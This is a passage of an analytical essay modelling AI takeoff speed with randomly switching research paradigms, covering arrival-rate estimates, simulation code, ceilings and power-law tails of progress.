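at each arrival: A becomes γ · A

Average growth is then θ · N · ln(γ). Productivity doesn't change between innovations, so all growth comes from jumps in level. The switching model uses the same link between research and arrivals, and adds continuous improvement within each regime.

It also departs from strict proportionality. The exponent p in the table assumes that extra AI copies help the search for paradigms no more than they help other research. With that exponent, arrivals are 8 times as frequent after ten doublings of software as at the start. If every copy could search independently, the exponent would be 1 and arrivals would be about 1,000 times as frequent. A forecast using the effort clock could depend more on this exponent than on q.

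Researchers can also decide how much to search. Jovanovic and Rob (1990), in *Long Waves and Short Waves*, model the trade-off between looking for a major discovery and refining earlier ones. How often major discoveries happen and how far people refine them are outputs of the model, and both depend on people's beliefs about what exploration will find and on the cost of a new discovery relative to refinement.

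For takeoff, this suggests that the arrival rate should rise as a paradigm runs out, because researchers have less to gain by refining it. Searching earlier may also slow current progress only modestly. With p at 0.3, moving half the AI workforce from refinement to search slows it by only 19 percent, because the remaining workers get in each other's way less. If half the compute has to move with them, the slowdown is about 34 percent under Forethought's central values. These figures illustrate the equations and don't estimate whether the search would succeed.

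On the software clock, paradigms arrive because progress makes them possible. Better tools might let researchers test ideas that were previously out of reach, for instance. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) gives a historical parallel. Hanson describes world output over about two million years as a sequence of three modes: hunting, farming and industry. One version of his approach adds up several exponentials:

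Y(t) = Σ c_i · 2^(t/τ_i)

Each mode i has its own doubling time τ_i and starting size c_i. Hanson finds that each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, and that output rose by a factor of a few hundred during each. A factor of 300 is about eight doublings. The modes lasted for very different numbers of years but similar numbers of doublings, as one would expect from a clock based on output. However, this evidence covers only three modes, and it concerns world output rather than AI software. In Hanson's equation, a new mode starts small and grows alongside the old one until it dominates, so a sudden break in r simplifies what could be a gradual change.

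The clocks diverge as soon as the pace changes. The next table shows how far each one advances while software doubles ten times without a switch, if p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes one month. One unit of effort is the work the starting workforce does in a month. The percentages are the chance of at least one arrival if arrivals average one per 20 units. This rate is arbitrary, and the table is only illustrative.

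| r | Calendar clock | Effort clock | Software clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 (26%) | 15 (53%) | 10 (39%) |
| 1 | 10 (39%) | 30 (78%) | 10 (39%) |
| 0.6 | 20 (64%) | 75 (98%) | 10 (39%) |

On the calendar clock, a fast regime is likely to last for more doublings than a slow one because each doubling takes less time. On the software clock, a regime's speed doesn't affect how many doublings it lasts. On the effort clock, there are more arrivals per doubling when research is hard, because each improvement takes more work.

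The two clocks differ most at a ceiling, where software stops doubling. The software clock then stops too, so no new paradigm arrives and software never improves again. The effort clock keeps running because the AI researchers are still working. Choosing between the clocks therefore partly means deciding whether work that produces no improvement can still lead to a new paradigm.

A modeller can run several clocks at once and add up their rates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the risk of catastrophe during takeoff, similarly combines two hazards. One accrues for every month a model is in use, and the other for every unit of capability gained, because nobody yet knows the properties of a stronger model. If developers pause capability research, the second hazard stops accruing and the first continues. A pause would likewise stop the software clock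 but not the calendar clock.

Past data probably isn't enough to tell which clock is right, because AI research has had too few transitions. Hamilton notes that transition probabilities can depend on earlier values of the series or on outside variables, which would cover all three clocks. But there are often too few transitions to estimate that dependence accurately, so most applications hold the probabilities constant.

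### The model in code

The following Python program combines these pieces. It draws a random distance to the arrival of the next regime, then advances one doubling at a time unless that arrival or the end of the run comes first.

```python
import random

def run(p, v0, r0, D, clock, q, months, limit, new_regime):
    t = n = m = F = 0.0           # time, doublings, doublings in regime, fishing-out
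    wait = random.expovariate(1)  # distance to the next arrival
    path = [(t, n)]
    while t < months and n < limit:
        v = v0 * 2**(p*n - F) if m < D else 0.0
        rate = {"calendar": q,
                "effort": q * 2**(p*n),
                "software": q * v}[clock]
        step = months - t
        if v > 0:
            step = min(step, 1/v)
        if rate > 0:
            step = min(step, wait/rate)
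        if v > 0:
            F += v*step * p / (r0 * (1 - m/D))
        t, n, m = t + step, n + v*step, m + v*step
        wait -= rate*step
        if wait < 1e-9:           # a new regime begins
            J, r0, D, k = new_regime()
            n, m, F = n + J, 0.0, k*F
            wait = random.expovariate(1)
        path.append((t, n))
    return path

def new_regime():
    J = 0                           # no jump in level
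    r0 = 0.4 * 9**random.random()   # between 0.4 and 3.6
    D = random.uniform(48, 128)     # doublings to the new ceiling
    k = 0.5                         # half the fishing-out carries over
    return J, r0, D, k
```

The ranges for r₀ and D are Forethought's, with 6 to 16 years of overall progress converted into doublings. The values of J and k are arbitrary. The program also needs an overall limit on software that no paradigm can exceed. Without one, a run of good regimes on the effort or software clock could keep raising the ceiling before software reached it, and software could still reach infinity.

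Setting q to 0 turns off the switches and leaves Forethought's rule. With p = 0.3, r₀ = 1.2, D = 88 and v₀ = 8/3 doublings per month (eight times the recent pace of one every three months), the program should give about 35 doublings in the first twelve months, as in the previous section.

A hand calculation shows how the order of regimes affects the length of a run. Suppose software doubles ten times at r = 2.5 and then ten times at r = 0.6, with a first doubling of one month, p at 0.3, no ceilings and full inheritance. The first ten doublings take about 6 months. By then the pace has risen 3.5-fold, so the next ten also take about 6 months despite the lower returns. In the opposite order, the first ten doublings take 20 months and the next ten take 24, because the r = 2.5 regime starts after the pace has fallen to a quarter of its original level. Both runs contain the same regimes and end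 with the same software and pace, but one takes 12 months and the other 44. A model that drew only the average r for each run would not capture this difference.

### How close existing takeoff models come

A brief search found no takeoff model that includes random changes of regime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a random catastrophe to a takeoff model, but the returns to research don't switch. Cunningham and colleagues come closer by letting the strength of each feedback loop vary, and they expect it to fall if human labour, compute or data becomes a bottleneck. But these changes depend on the state of the inputs, and no new paradigm arrives at random to reverse them.

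Randomness can also enter a growth model without any regimes. David Roodman does this for the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The predictable part of his equation is

dY/dt = s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y

where Y is world output. If s and B are positive, growth eventually speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman adds a continuous stream of random shocks whose size also depends on Y, so the date at which output would become infinite varies from one run to the next. The exponent B stays the same throughout. A lucky run gets ahead of schedule, but the relationship between the size of the economy and its growth never changes.

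Applied to AI, a model like Roodman's would add uncertainty to the timing of a takeoff while keeping a single r. That may be enough if progress comes from many small discoveries, so that luck partly averages out, but not if a few discoveries change how productive all later research is. The long historical record does not clearly support either picture. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who fitted the acceleration of population and productivity over the last million years with one continuous feedback loop, while Hanson fits much the same history with a few separate modes. On Kremer's account, the next acceleration should grow out of the current trend, but on Hanson's, a faster mode could appear while the current one still looks steady.

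## How often do new paradigms arrive, and does more research bring them sooner?

A switching model needs an arrival rate for new paradigms, but AI has had very few switches to estimate it from. Modern deep learning dates from 2012, when AlexNet, a large neural network, won a contest for labelling images. Two later changes are strong candidates for new paradigms. In 2017, researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning to train these models to reason step by step, rewarding them for correct answers. That makes two switches in the fourteen years to 2026, or about 0.14 a year.

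If switches arrive independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Two switches in fourteen years then give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.5 a year, so the average wait for a new paradigm could be between two and nearly sixty years. This interval accounts for chance but not for disagreement about which events to count.

The count excludes AlexNet, although deep learning was as much a new paradigm as the transformer, because the window was chosen to start with AlexNet in 2012. If the true rate is q, counting the event that opens a window of T years gives an average estimate of q + 1/T. Here, counting AlexNet would give three events in fourteen years, raising the estimate by half, from 0.14 to 0.21 a year. Ending the window on an event also inflates the estimate. If the window ended in 2024, the two switches would give 0.17 a year.

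### What counts as a paradigm

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that human-level AI could be close even if it needs a new paradigm. It gives a longer list of landmarks on the way to modern language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024.

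Steven Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* (2025) uses a much stricter standard for what counts as a new paradigm. Byrnes treats large language models as one paradigm and expects the next to be a very different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. By that standard, no new paradigm has arrived since the transformer.

The table shows how these choices change the estimate. Every window runs to 2026 and leaves out the event that opens it.

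| What counts | Events | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transformer, since 2012 | 1 in 14 years | 0.07 | 0.002–0.40 |
| The transformer and reinforcement learning for reasoning, since 2012 | 2 in 14 years | 0.14 | 0.02–0.52 |
| Astral Codex Ten's list, since 2010 | 3 in 16 years | 0.19 | 0.04–0.55 |
| Astral Codex Ten's list, since 1967 | 4 in 59 years | 0.07 | 0.02–0.17 |
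| A replacement for language models, since 2017 | 0 in 9 years | 0 | 0–0.41 |

The rows that use Astral Codex Ten's list also give reason to doubt that the rate is constant. At 0.19 paradigms a year, the chance of a gap as long as the one between 1967 and 2010 would be about 1 in 3,000. Paradigms may have started arriving faster. Alternatively, anyone who draws up such a list in 2026 knows which ideas led to today's systems, and so may divide recent history more finely than earlier history.

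### How much progress came from a few changes

One could also identify paradigms by how much they contributed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tries to trace the sources of gains in language models' training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measuring each gain by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance.

Researchers trained small models with individual components removed or replaced, and found that most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. It reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023.

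The other large change came in 2022, when researchers worked out a better way to divide compute between bigger models and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the other innovations they include contribute a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. In doublings, the transformer accounts for 8.5 of the 11.7, the new division of compute for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4, so the top two supply 88 percent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

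The total gain depends heavily on the extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25 percent in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860, but the same two large changes still account for most of the gain in both cases. An earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues put the total at 22,000, about 6.5 times as large. If small improvements explained that whole difference, the two large changes would still supply about 72 percent of the doublings.

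Two large changes in eleven years is a rate of 0.18 a year, close to the base rate above, but only the transformer appears in both counts. Few people would call a better division of compute a paradigm, and the study ends before reinforcement learning for reasoning was introduced. The study also measures the level of efficiency rather than r. To learn whether the transformer changed returns, we would need to know how much research each doubling took before and after 2017.

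### Jumps in other technologies

A larger sample has to come from outside AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps (AI Impacts, 2019) and eventually studied 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

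AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal a hundred years of progress, so the new record came 95 years early. Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and fifteen had one of more than a hundred. In twelve trends, or 32 percent, a jump of more than a hundred years also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. These large, clear jumps occurred about 0.001 times a year in the average trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound.

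That rate is over a hundred times lower than 0.14, but it isn't an estimate of how often paradigms arrive, because a paradigm can transform a field without producing a ten-year jump. In a field that already moves quickly, a jump of that size is enormous. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency doubled every eight months, and at that pace ten years of progress is a gain of about 33,000-fold. The transformer's 352-fold advantage equals only 5.6 years of progress, so it would not count as a jump. AlexNet doesn't count either, since AI Impacts found that it was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

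Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant to r. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found at least one sharp change of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of them, such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7. However, the trends plot progress against time, not research effort. A steeper trend could mean that research had become more productive, or that a promising discovery had attracted more researchers. Grace calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking.

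### Would automated researchers find paradigms faster?

Chan and colleagues treat new paradigms as one more product of AI research, so automating that research should bring them sooner. They estimate that once AI systems match experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. In some situations, AI systems already predict better than experts which research ideas will work. That skill could help in the search for new paradigms if it extends to unfamiliar ideas.

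Byrnes doubts that AI agents will find the next paradigm. He expects language models to help researchers as programming libraries and search engines do, without becoming independent scientists. He also argues that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time even when the reward is large. Suitcases could have had wheels many years earlier, and no one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare where the potential profits are extreme.

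These examples show that effort doesn't guarantee a discovery, but more effort could still shorten the wait. Byrnes also makes a stronger claim, that language models will never be able to do this kind of research, so he mainly disagrees with the assumption that AI can take over all AI research. He guesses, with little confidence, that human-level AI is 5 to 25 years away. If that were the average wait for a new paradigm, the arrival rate would be 0.04 to 0.2 a year, well within the range from past switches.

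Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI becomes very good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others. If it was very good at refining existing methods but remained poor at inventing new ones, progress within a paradigm would speed up, while new paradigms would keep arriving at close to their historical rate.

Hardware may also limit how often new paradigms arrive. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, suggests thinking of possible improvements as pools that become available as compute grows. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a plausible example. A model must sometimes succeed at a task before rewards can reinforce the success, so the method may hardly work below a certain scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation whose benefits grow with compute may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so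 researchers without enough compute could overlook it.

If compute stays fixed during a software explosion, no further pools of improvements open, but new paradigms could still arrive. Forethought notes that the pools available at that scale may contain many more improvements than earlier ones did, and concludes that the argument could count for or against an explosion. Byrnes considers hardware less important, and guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system in the next paradigm.

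Slow experiments would also limit how often new paradigms arrive. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If researchers could recognise a new paradigm only after a full-scale run, they could complete at most four runs one after another each year, however many AI copies worked on the problem. They could run several at once, but only by dividing the available compute among them.

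The historical evidence that more research brings new paradigms sooner is weak. Grace finds no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800, and seven of the nine clear ones since 1900 had happened by 1960. That is surprising if arrivals rise in proportion to research, although jumps are measured in years of progress, so they must be larger to count once a trend has sped up. Individual cases also differ. The Manhattan Project devoted huge resources to nuclear weapons, but only after physicists had discovered fission. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until an unexpected class of materials turned out to superconduct at higher temperatures.

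The dates of past paradigm switches in AI provide another rough test. AlexNet came in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort grew by 30 percent a year from 2012 and that new paradigms arrived in proportion to it. On average, half of the arrivals between 2012 and 2026 would then come after mid-2023. If there were two arrivals in that period, the chance that at least one came by 2017 would be only about 14 percent. The transformer's early arrival is therefore slight evidence against a proportional relationship. But paradigms may also get harder to find, which would hide the effect of extra effort, and two arrivals are too few to settle the question.

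The disagreement about whether more research brings new paradigms sooner matters as much to a forecast as the uncertainty in the base rate. The next table gives the chance of at least one new paradigm in the first year after full automation. The right-hand column assumes that AI speeds up the search eightfold, which is Forethought's median for the initial speed-up of software progress, and that the pace then stays constant. The figures are illustrative.

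| Arrival rate before automation | AI research has no effect on arrivals | Arrivals are eight times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year | 2% | 15% |
| 0.14 a year | 13% | 67% |
| 0.5 a year | 39% | 98% |

### When small switches average out

AI progress may come from many small, overlapping paradigms, with some methods starting to produce gains as others stop. Overall progress would then follow a smooth trend, and a forecaster could ignore the switches and use a single value of r.

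Treating paradigm switches as one smooth trend is right if they are numerous, small and independent. Because φ depends on 1/r, many short regimes together behave like one regime whose 1/r is the average of theirs. If each regime draws its r from Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6, lasts for the same number of doublings and inherits all the earlier fishing-out, and r doesn't decline along the way, the average of 1/r is 1.01. This is equivalent to a constant r of 0.99, which gives almost no acceleration, whereas a constant r equal to the median draw of 1.2 would give steady acceleration.

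A run follows that trend more closely when it passes through more regimes. If p is again 0.3, for illustration, and twenty doublings are split equally among a hundred regimes, a deviation of one standard deviation changes the final pace by a factor of about 1.3. With only two regimes, the factor is about 6, and a forecast based on the average would be of little use.

Past gains in training efficiency look more like the case with two regimes. A standard measure of concentration is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared contributions, which gives 100 for a hundred equal contributions. For the doublings that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to each source, it gives about 1.8, however finely one divides the small improvements. Those improvements are also not fully independent. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested, including the move to transformers,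 efficiency in small models rose 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

A smooth trend in the data can come from one large switch as well as from many small ones. The same paper considers a series of transformers that share one design and differ only in training compute. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year without any new discovery. The transformer was a single large switch, but its benefits arrived gradually because developers kept adding compute. If compute were fixed, that source of smoothness would disappear.

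In a July 2026 note, Byrnes considers the popular account of a long tail of small improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent it is true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, and he doesn't expect it to apply to a brain-like successor. Small switches could therefore average out for years within the current paradigm without indicating that a larger one is coming.

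Averaging also smooths a total more reliably than a record, which depends only on the best performer. Grace expects uneven narrow trends to combine into a smoother broad one, but notes that the opposite can happen when a fast-improving technology overtakes the leader. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but ocean liners still held the record for crossing the Atlantic because no plane could fly that far. In 1919, the first non-stop flight crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. AI developers likewise tend to use the best method available, so a new paradigm could improve steadily for years but not affect overall progress until it overtook the old one.

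## Do switching returns make extreme takeoff speeds more likely?

Random switches in returns can make very fast and very slow takeoffs more or less common. The extreme outcomes at either end of a distribution are called its tails, and a tail is heavy when those outcomes are fairly likely. Frequent switches can make both tails lighter, even though they add randomness, because an extreme takeoff usually requires a long run of good or bad luck, and frequent switches interrupt such runs. The figures below illustrate the switching model's equations and are not forecasts.

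### Frequent switches cancel out

Suppose that r is equally likely to be 2.5 or 0.6, that p is 0.3, and that software doubles 30 times. Suppose also that there is no ceiling and that all earlier fishing-out carries over to each new regime. If one draw of r lasts for all 30 doublings, the pace of progress ends up either 42 times faster than at the start or 64 times slower. Measured in doublings of the pace, these outcomes are 5.4 and −6, with a standard deviation of 5.7.

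If the model instead draws a new r every ten doublings, the standard deviation falls to 3.3. The pace still rises 42-fold if all three draws are high, but the chance of that is one in eight instead of one in two. The next table shows how long the 30 doublings take if the first takes a month.

| Time for 30 doublings | One draw of r for the whole run | A new draw every ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
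| Under a year | 50% | 25% |
| One to ten years | 0% | 50% |
| Over ten years | 50% | 25% |

Switching halves the chance of each extreme here. Both columns use the same two values of r with the same odds but give very different forecasts, which answers the objection that switching models only repeat the uncertainty about r that forecasters already include. Adding switches to Forethought's simulation, with the same range for r and the same ceiling, should make r produce fewer extreme runs. Switches widen the spread only compared with a model that uses a single, known value of r.

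*Determination of Pareto Exponents in Economic Models Driven by Markov Multiplicative Processes* (Beare and Toda, 2022) proves a related result for the sizes of units such as firms and personal fortunes. In the model, each unit grows at a rate that depends on its type, switches type at random, and is occasionally replaced by a new unit of size 1. The sizes of the largest units then follow a power law: the chance that a unit exceeds a large size s is roughly proportional to s^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail.

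They show that α falls as types become more persistent, provided that growth and survival depend on only the current type or only the previous one. In their example, units grow by about 3 percent or 1 percent per period and have a 5 percent chance of being replaced. α is about 1.7 if types never change and 2.56 if they change every period. Raising a threshold tenfold makes a unit 50 times less likely to exceed it with the lower α, and about 360 times less likely with the higher one.

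The effect can be large in real data. *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails* (Beare and Toda, 2017) studies the populations of Japanese municipalities between 1970 and 2010, which follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3. A model with independent growth in each period implies an exponent of 8 or 9, which would mean far fewer large cities than Japan has. A model in which municipalities switch between persistent growth states gives an exponent close to the observed one. For takeoff, this suggests that the average length of a regime matters as much as the spread of r.

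### When the switch itself brings the gains

The cancelling argument depends on the assumption that a switch changes only the later rate of progress. Beare and Toda give a counterexample in which a unit doubles in size whenever it changes type and otherwise stays the same size, so more frequent switching makes the upper tail heavier. With a 5 percent chance of replacement each period, their formula gives a tail exponent of 0.07 if the type changes every period and 0.61 if it changes in a tenth of periods.

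A new AI paradigm could work similarly if it brought an immediate jump in software or freed researchers from some of the earlier fishing-out. If the three regimes in the example above inherit no fishing-out (k = 0), each switch raises the pace immediately, even when the new r is low. Half of the runs then complete the 30 doublings within nine months, and the slowest takes 23 months instead of 35 years.

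This change shifts the whole distribution towards fast takeoffs rather than making both tails heavier. The chance of finishing within a year is again 50 percent, as with one lasting draw, but the slow tail disappears. Assuming fresh starts therefore rules out most slow takeoffs before the modeller chooses a distribution for r.

### Returns outside the estimated range

A new paradigm could have returns well outside the range forecasters consider today. Today's evidence comes from existing methods, so a range that fits those methods well could still be too narrow for later ones. Widening the range makes both tails heavier, but one much more than the other.

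Forethought's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose new regimes can extend this range by a factor of three at each end, with p still at 0.3 and a first doubling of one month. If r stays constant at 3.6, software reaches infinity in the equation after 7.2 months. At r = 10.8, it takes 5.8 months, and even an unlimited r would only reduce this to 5.3 months. At the low end, ten doublings take about five years at r = 0.4 and more than 20,000 years at r = 0.13. The wider range slows the slowest takeoffs far more than it speeds up the fastest, because φ can never exceed p but can fall without limit.

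Researchers would presumably abandon a method with an r of 0.13 if they had a better one, so the extra slow runs are plausible only if the old paradigm has also run out or researchers take a long time to recognise their mistake.

A new regime can make the fastest runs much faster only if it changes more than r. If it depended less on experiments and so raised p from 0.3 to 0.6 at the outset, the time to infinity at r = 3.6 would fall from 7.2 months to 3.9. An immediate jump in the pace would also shorten every later doubling. Forecasters who expect a new paradigm to produce an exceptionally fast takeoff should therefore say which of these changes they expect it to bring.

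### A new ceiling

A switch can also prolong a period of fast progress by raising the ceiling. Forethought assumes ceilings at most 16 years of progress away, which rules out 30 years of progress in one year. It writes that such a year would need either about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift that brought great progress without much more effective compute (hardware multiplied by software efficiency). It considers the paradigm shift more likely.

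One run shows how tightly the ceiling limits the fastest takeoffs. It uses the highest r and the furthest ceiling in Forethought's ranges, with p at 0.3 and the median initial speed-up of 8, so the first doubling lasts 0.375 months. The ceiling is 128 doublings away. Software completes about 125 of them in three months, which is equivalent to 15.6 years of overall progress. Returns then collapse, and the next doubling takes about three weeks, the one after that seven months, and the last one 18 years.

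Thirty years of progress would take 240 doublings, so at least one new paradigm has to begin along the way, and it has to arrive soon. How likely that is depends on whether paradigms arrive at a rate per calendar year or per doubling of software. The record since 2012 suggested a rate of 0.14 paradigms a year. If the rate is per calendar year, the chance of an arrival during the three months is only about 3 percent. If it is per doubling, the same record implies about one paradigm every 29 doublings, and the chance is about 99 percent.

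The software clock would make a higher ceiling almost certain, but it would also bring back the cancelling effect. A run of 240 doublings would pass through about eight regimes. If each regime's r is drawn from Forethought's range and each inherits all the earlier fishing-out, r averages close to 1 and progress hardly accelerates. An eightfold speed-up with no acceleration brings four years of progress in a year. Reaching 30 years of progress in a year would also require the new regimes to have favourable returns, a partial fresh start, or jumps in level.

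A higher ceiling therefore removes an obstacle to extreme speed but doesn't itself make progress faster. It matters most if the same paradigm shift also restores high returns. The two might well occur together, because a method with far more room for improvement could also have more easy improvements left. A model that draws the new ceiling and the new r independently would miss this correlation.

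### Fast regimes may finish before they can be replaced

If switches arrive at a fixed rate per calendar year, they rarely interrupt a fast regime because it ends so quickly. At r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, with a first doubling of 0.375 months and no ceiling, software reaches infinity in the equation after 3.2 months. If new regimes arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance that one begins before then is about 2.6 percent.

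Slow regimes last long enough that a switch is likely. With r = 0.6 and the same start, 30 doublings take about 13 years, and the chance that a new regime begins in that time is 73 percent. The calendar clock therefore preserves nearly all of the fast tail while giving slow runs a chance to switch regimes. Switching does not help slow runs much in the short term, because a new regime that inherits the old fishing-out starts at a reduced pace. The chance of completing 30 doublings within five years rises only from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

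This protection disappears on the other two clocks. On the software clock, a new regime is certain to begin before a run reaches infinity, because the run would have to pass through infinitely many doublings. The same is true on the effort clock, because the total effort has no limit. Each time software doubles, the research workforce's contribution to the search grows by a factor of 2^p, while the time per doubling shrinks only by a factor of 2^φ. Since φ is always below p when r is finite, the effort spent on each doubling keeps growing.

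A switching rate of 0.1 per year, converted to the software clock at the recent pace of four doublings a year, means that a regime lasts 40 doublings on average, equivalent to five years of overall progress. The fast regime then has about a 14 percent chance of lasting 80 doublings, or ten years of overall progress. On the calendar clock, that chance is over 97 percent.

But a switch to poor returns doesn't stop progress immediately. After 40 doublings at r = 2.5, the pace has risen almost 150-fold. If r then drops to 0.6 and the pace carries over, the next 40 doublings take less than five months. The whole run still fits ten years of progress into eight months, even though half of its doublings happen at the lower r. So a fast start can be enough for an extreme takeoff, even if the high returns don't last.

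### Regimes of random length

Random timing can itself create a heavy tail, even if every fast regime grows at the same rate. Suppose software grows exponentially at rate g, starting from 1, until the regime ends. If the chance of ending is always η per unit of time, the regime's length T follows an exponential distribution. The chance that software exceeds some level s before the regime ends is then

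P(S > s) = P(T > ln(s)/g) = e^(−η · ln(s)/g) = s^(−η/g)

This is a power law with exponent η/g. Beare and Toda trace the result to a 1957 paper by Herman Wold and Peter Whittle on the distribution of wealth. Faster growth or a lower ending rate makes the exponent smaller and the tail heavier.

Suppose software doubles every month and regimes last ten months on average. Then g is 0.69 per month, η is 0.1 per month, and the exponent is 0.14. If every regime lasted exactly ten months, each would improve software about a thousandfold. With random lengths, 37 percent of regimes improve it more than a thousandfold, 14 percent more than a millionfold, and 5 percent more than a billionfold. Because the exponent is below 1, the average improvement is infinite, dominated by a few enormous outcomes. In practice, a ceiling would cut off the power law, and the average would depend mostly on where that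 ceiling was.

The tail looks much less dramatic if progress is counted in doublings. On that scale it is exponential, with each extra ten doublings multiplying the chance by 0.37. Forethought's years of progress are also a logarithmic measure of software. Ord notes a similar ambiguity in measures of AI ability. Elo scores for chess programs have risen roughly linearly, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent, from which the scores are calculated, have risen exponentially. A forecaster who reports a power law should say what quantity follows it.

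Even when growth is measured in doublings, periods of random length produce more extreme outcomes than random growth over a fixed period. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (2024) explains that random proportional growth observed at a fixed time gives a lognormal distribution, so the number of doublings follows a bell curve. Suppose this curve has an average and standard deviation of ten doublings, as in the example above. The chance of exceeding 60 doublings is then about 1 in 3.5 million, compared with about 1 in 400 when the lengths are exponentially distributed.

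The same formula applies to the pace of progress, which matters more directly for takeoff speed. Regime length is now measured in doublings and averages 40. At r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, the pace grows by about 12.5 percent per doubling in continuous terms, so the exponent is 0.025/0.125, or 0.2. The pace rises more than a thousandfold in 25 percent of these regimes. If every regime lasted exactly 40 doublings, it would always rise about 150-fold. At r = 0.6, the pace falls below a thousandth of its starting level in 29 percent of regimes. Random lengths therefore make both tails of the pace heavier.

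Real regimes will not have exactly the same chance of ending at every moment. According to *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020), the power law only requires the chance of a very long duration to decay exponentially. Short and medium durations can follow a different pattern. But if a paradigm becomes steadily more likely to end as it ages, long durations are rarer than under exponential decay, and the tail is thinner than a power law.

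Beare and Toda's general result covers growth that also switches between several types before it ends. The exponent α is the positive solution of

ρ(Π ⊙ Υ ⊙ Ψ(α)) = 1

Each entry in the combined matrix is the product of three numbers for a move from one type to another: the chance of the move, the chance of surviving it, and the average value of the growth factor's α-th power. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue, which measures how fast values grow under repeated multiplication by the matrix. With one type and constant growth, the solution is again η/g.

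The theorem doesn't apply directly to the full switching model. It requires a fixed, finite number of types, but the switching model draws each new r from a continuous range. Beare and Toda mention infinitely many types as a possible extension. They also assume that growth is proportional to size within each type, which is true of software only when r is 1. The theorem is a good guide to how persistence and random endings affect the tails, but calculating the chance of a particular takeoff speed would still require simulations.

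### The slow tail

Waiting for a new paradigm can make a slow takeoff much slower. In Forethought's simulation, software always has room for at least six years' worth of progress after AI takes over the research. If the current paradigm allowed much less progress than that, further progress would have to wait for a new one, and the length of that wait would affect takeoff speed more than r.

At a constant rate of 0.14 switches a year, the average wait for a switch is about seven years, and 6 percent of waits last more than 20 years. But estimates of the rate from past switches are very uncertain. If rates of 0.02, 0.14 and 0.5 a year are equally likely, the chance of waiting more than 20 years rises to 24 percent, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years rises from about 0.1 percent to 12 percent. Nearly all of these long waits come from the lowest rate. A forecast that uses only the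 central estimate therefore greatly understates the chance of a long wait.

Automated research would shorten the wait for a new paradigm if it made paradigms easier to find. If they arrived eight times as often, the average wait at the central rate would fall from seven years to less than one. The slow tail thus consists mainly of futures in which AI is good at refining existing methods but adds little to the search for new paradigms, or in which paradigms were always rare.

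In Forethought's model, a run that reaches the ceiling never progresses again, so even a 50-year wait followed by a new regime would allow more progress. Switching makes the slow tail heavier by allowing a nearer ceiling, but it also makes the resulting stop temporary. The nearer ceiling makes it less likely that AI becomes vastly more capable within a few years of automation, while new regimes that arrive later make it more likely that this happens eventually.

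### What limits the fastest runs

With no ceiling, the fast tail has no upper limit in a continuous equation. Ord gives an exact condition for when this leads to infinite capability at a finite date. If capability A grows at the rate f(A), the date is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite and f(A) is positive throughout, capability reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. A growth rate of A·log(A) narrowly fails it, but A·log(A)² satisfies it.

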